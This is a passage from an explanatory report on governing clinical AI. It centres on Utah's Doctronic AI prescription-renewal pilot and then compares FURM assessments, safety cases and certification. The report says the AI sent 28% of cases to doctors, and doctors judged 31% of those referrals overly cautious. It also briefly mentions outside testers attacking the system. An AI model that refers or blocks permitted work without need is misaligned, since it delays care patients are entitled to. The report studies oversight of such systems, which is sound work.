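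The Office also feared that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Those people could have taken the free appointment, so the rule would mainly have excluded patients who refused both options.

#### Physician review and the first results

Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Even if doctors found no errors in the first phase, that would be weak evidence about rare harm. With 192 drugs, the first phase averages little more than one patient per drug. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that 250 renewals included no dangerous ones.

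Published accounts of these phases differ. Becker's reports 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would total 2,250 across the nine listed classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. A reviewer should rely on the signed text and ask for every amendment, since the Office's director can change the protocol in writing.

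The agreement names measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no level that the system must reach. Utah has since set pass marks for two systems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes those for a refill system from a company called Legion, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes those for Nolla Health's software, which prescribes acne creams.

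| Pilot | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review afterwards | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | None in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 95% agreement, and no missed case that required a hard stop |

A pass mark for agreement between an AI and doctors has to include a definition of agreement. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, though a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. If a renewal counts as correct when either doctor approved it, agreement rises to 97%. Doctronic would fail both of the later pilots' tests at 91%, but at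 97% it would pass Nolla's and still fail Legion's.

The 97% is also too high, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned and so could only raise the score. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Office now expects companies to compare how often the AI disagrees with doctors to how often two people disagree. To make that comparison, a second doctor must also review some of the renewals that the first approved.

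Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements using information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. The state has since started an independent review. Doctronic's main evidence from before the launch is weaker still. The company reported that the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations, but urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on how a patient has changed since her last check.

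The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Office isn't in a hurry for that. In the same report, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it originally received. Making the AI less cautious would be such a change and should require validating it again.

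#### One wrong renewal, from error to remedy

Consider an invented patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner whose safe dose can depend on kidney function. Her kidneys have deteriorated since her last test, and she doesn't know. The original plan would handle her case like this:

1. Her bottle and her pharmacy record match, she reports no new problems, and the AI recommends another 90 days.
2. In the first phase a doctor reads the AI's summary, but it contains no recent kidney test. In the third phase, there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor ever reads it.
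3. The pharmacist sees that the prescription came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, but has no kidney test either.
4. Three weeks later she bleeds and goes to hospital, where nobody asks who renewed the drug.
5. Doctronic must report harm to the state only if it "becomes aware" of it, and nothing in the plan requires it to contact her.
6. If she does make the connection, she can complain to the Office. But the agreement releases the AI from the telehealth rule that patients must get their medical records, so she may have to rely on federal privacy law to see the file.
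7. If she sues, the company can point to its terms of service. In May these still denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

The Office found the last problem itself and proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. But Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether a company in this position has a doctor's responsibility.

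The state's licensing division won't act against a doctor who relied on the AI and did nothing except serve as the named prescriber. That is fair to the doctor, who may never have seen the case, but it means the person named on the prescription doesn't answer for the decision. The agreement doesn't name an accountable medical owner at Doctronic instead.

Patients, pharmacists and the software can all send a case to a doctor, which is a good feature of the escalation process, but the agreement sets no deadline for the doctor's answer. A patient whose bottle the software can't read, or whose name doesn't match, gets only an email address for technical support and could run out of medicine while waiting.

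Doctronic has to report approvals, refusals, agreement rates and complaints to the Office every month, which is more regular data than many hospitals demand of a vendor. After about three months, the Office had received two reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because Doctronic's doctors follow up with patients only "as needed", and the agreement doesn't require them to contact every patient after a renewal. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the Office judged unlikely to harm typical users.

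#### A verdict on the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

The refusal was defensible. As the Office notes in its memo, doctors often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. But the board was right that doctors should have seen the plan first, and some of the Office's later safety proposals address concerns that medical and pharmacy board members had raised. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the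 reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

On the published evidence, a reviewer could approve the first phase with conditions but should refuse to start the second until Doctronic and the state have done the following:

- named a medical owner at Doctronic who can halt the system
- obtained recent test results for every drug that needs them, or removed those drugs
- set a pass mark, with independent doctors judging a random sample of approvals and referrals from the patients' full records
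- contacted each patient after 30 days to ask about harm
- set a deadline for escalated cases, with an emergency refill from the pharmacist where one is safe
- fixed a limit at which renewals return to full physician review

The agreement lets the Office end the pilot at any time for any reason, but that power does not replace a limit set in advance. In its newer application form, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Office asks companies to provide a protocol for returning to the previous phase when results worsen.

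### Three existing kinds of review

Stanford Health Care uses FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessments to examine one tool at a time. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of an assessment, which are an ethical review, a simulation of the tool's usefulness, a financial projection, checks on whether the hospital's computer systems can support the tool, and plans for deployment and monitoring. Of the first six tools assessed, two had moved on to planning and implementation.

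The simulation is the part most worth copying, because a safe tool may still be useless. If an alert finds 50 patients a day but nurses can visit only ten, better accuracy won't help the other 40. A patient's right to challenge a decision isn't among the main components, so a hospital would have to add it.

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. Plan A's main claim might be that at most 3% of suspensions are wrongful. Smaller claims support it, such as that specialists correct nearly all wrong flags, and each is listed with its evidence and assumptions. The format works well for exposing gaps between requirements. If the evidence about specialists assumes ten minutes per case but the budget pays for only three, the evidence no longer supports the claim. NHS standards already require English hospitals to produce a version of this, called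 a safety case.

The weakness of a safety case is that its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. A reviewer can counter this by asking someone to write the best argument that the system is unsafe and making the deployer answer it.

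The Joint Commission's certification, available since June 2026, assesses the organisation. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, performance monitoring, and transparency with training. The certification doesn't validate individual products, so a certified hospital could still use a poor sepsis alert.

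Baker Donelson suggests that the certificate may help a hospital show in court that it used AI responsibly. That gives hospitals a reason to seek it, but a patient's safety depends on the particular tool. The three reviews complement each other. The certificate covers whether a hospital can govern AI at all, FURM assesses whether a tool is worth having, and an assurance case tests whether the safety claim follows from the evidence. A small hospital that can do only one should probably write a short assurance case for its riskiest tool.

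### Paperwork and delay

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use a checklist to remind reviewers of issues they might forget. Critics of checklists argue that ethical judgement depends on context and that people who have ticked every box come to believe they have complied, a risk Prégent and Grinbaum accept. In their three-hour training sessions, groups of up to seven people decide which problems in a realistic case are most serious, choose measures and defend the trade-offs. Participants in early sessions had trouble connecting the problems they found to the relevant requirement. An untrained hospital committee given the evidence table above should expect the same difficulty.

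Paperwork also fails when the people doing the work never see it. Baker Donelson cites data in which only 29% of providers knew their organisation's main AI policies. A reviewer can easily test this by asking a nurse on the ward what she would do if the alert stopped working.

There is little direct evidence that governance reviews of AI improve outcomes. Utah's reviews changed the drug list, the questions the software should ask and the tests for later pilots, but nobody has shown that patients did better as a result.

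Surgery is an imperfect comparison. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant reduction in deaths across 101 hospitals. Neither study randomised hospitals, and the first may have exaggerated the effect. A likely explanation for the different results is that the eight hospitals worked hard to put the checklist into practice, while many in Ontario adopted it because the province told them to report on it. If so, a compulsory review that checks only for documents would probably achieve little.

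The other objection is that delay also harms patients. Utah's Office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Only some of those deaths result from difficulty renewing a prescription, and the Office doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot improves adherence. But if it does, each month of delay causes harm that won't appear in incident reports.

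This is a strong argument against refusing a useful system outright, but a much weaker one against using it under supervision. Patients in the pilot's first phase can already get renewals at any hour, with a doctor checking each one. Extending that phase mainly takes more of doctors' time and makes renewals somewhat slower. Plan A's revised trial also brings offenders to specialists from the first day and delays only the suspensions that no person has approved.

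Reviewers can reduce the remaining delay by matching the length of the review to the stakes. A tool that sorts a hospital's meeting requests may need an hour of review, while one that renews prescriptions for blood thinners may need months. The reviewer should also have a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal, so that the deployer knows what to fix. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the executive owner can take the plan to the board, but the plan shouldn't count as approved.
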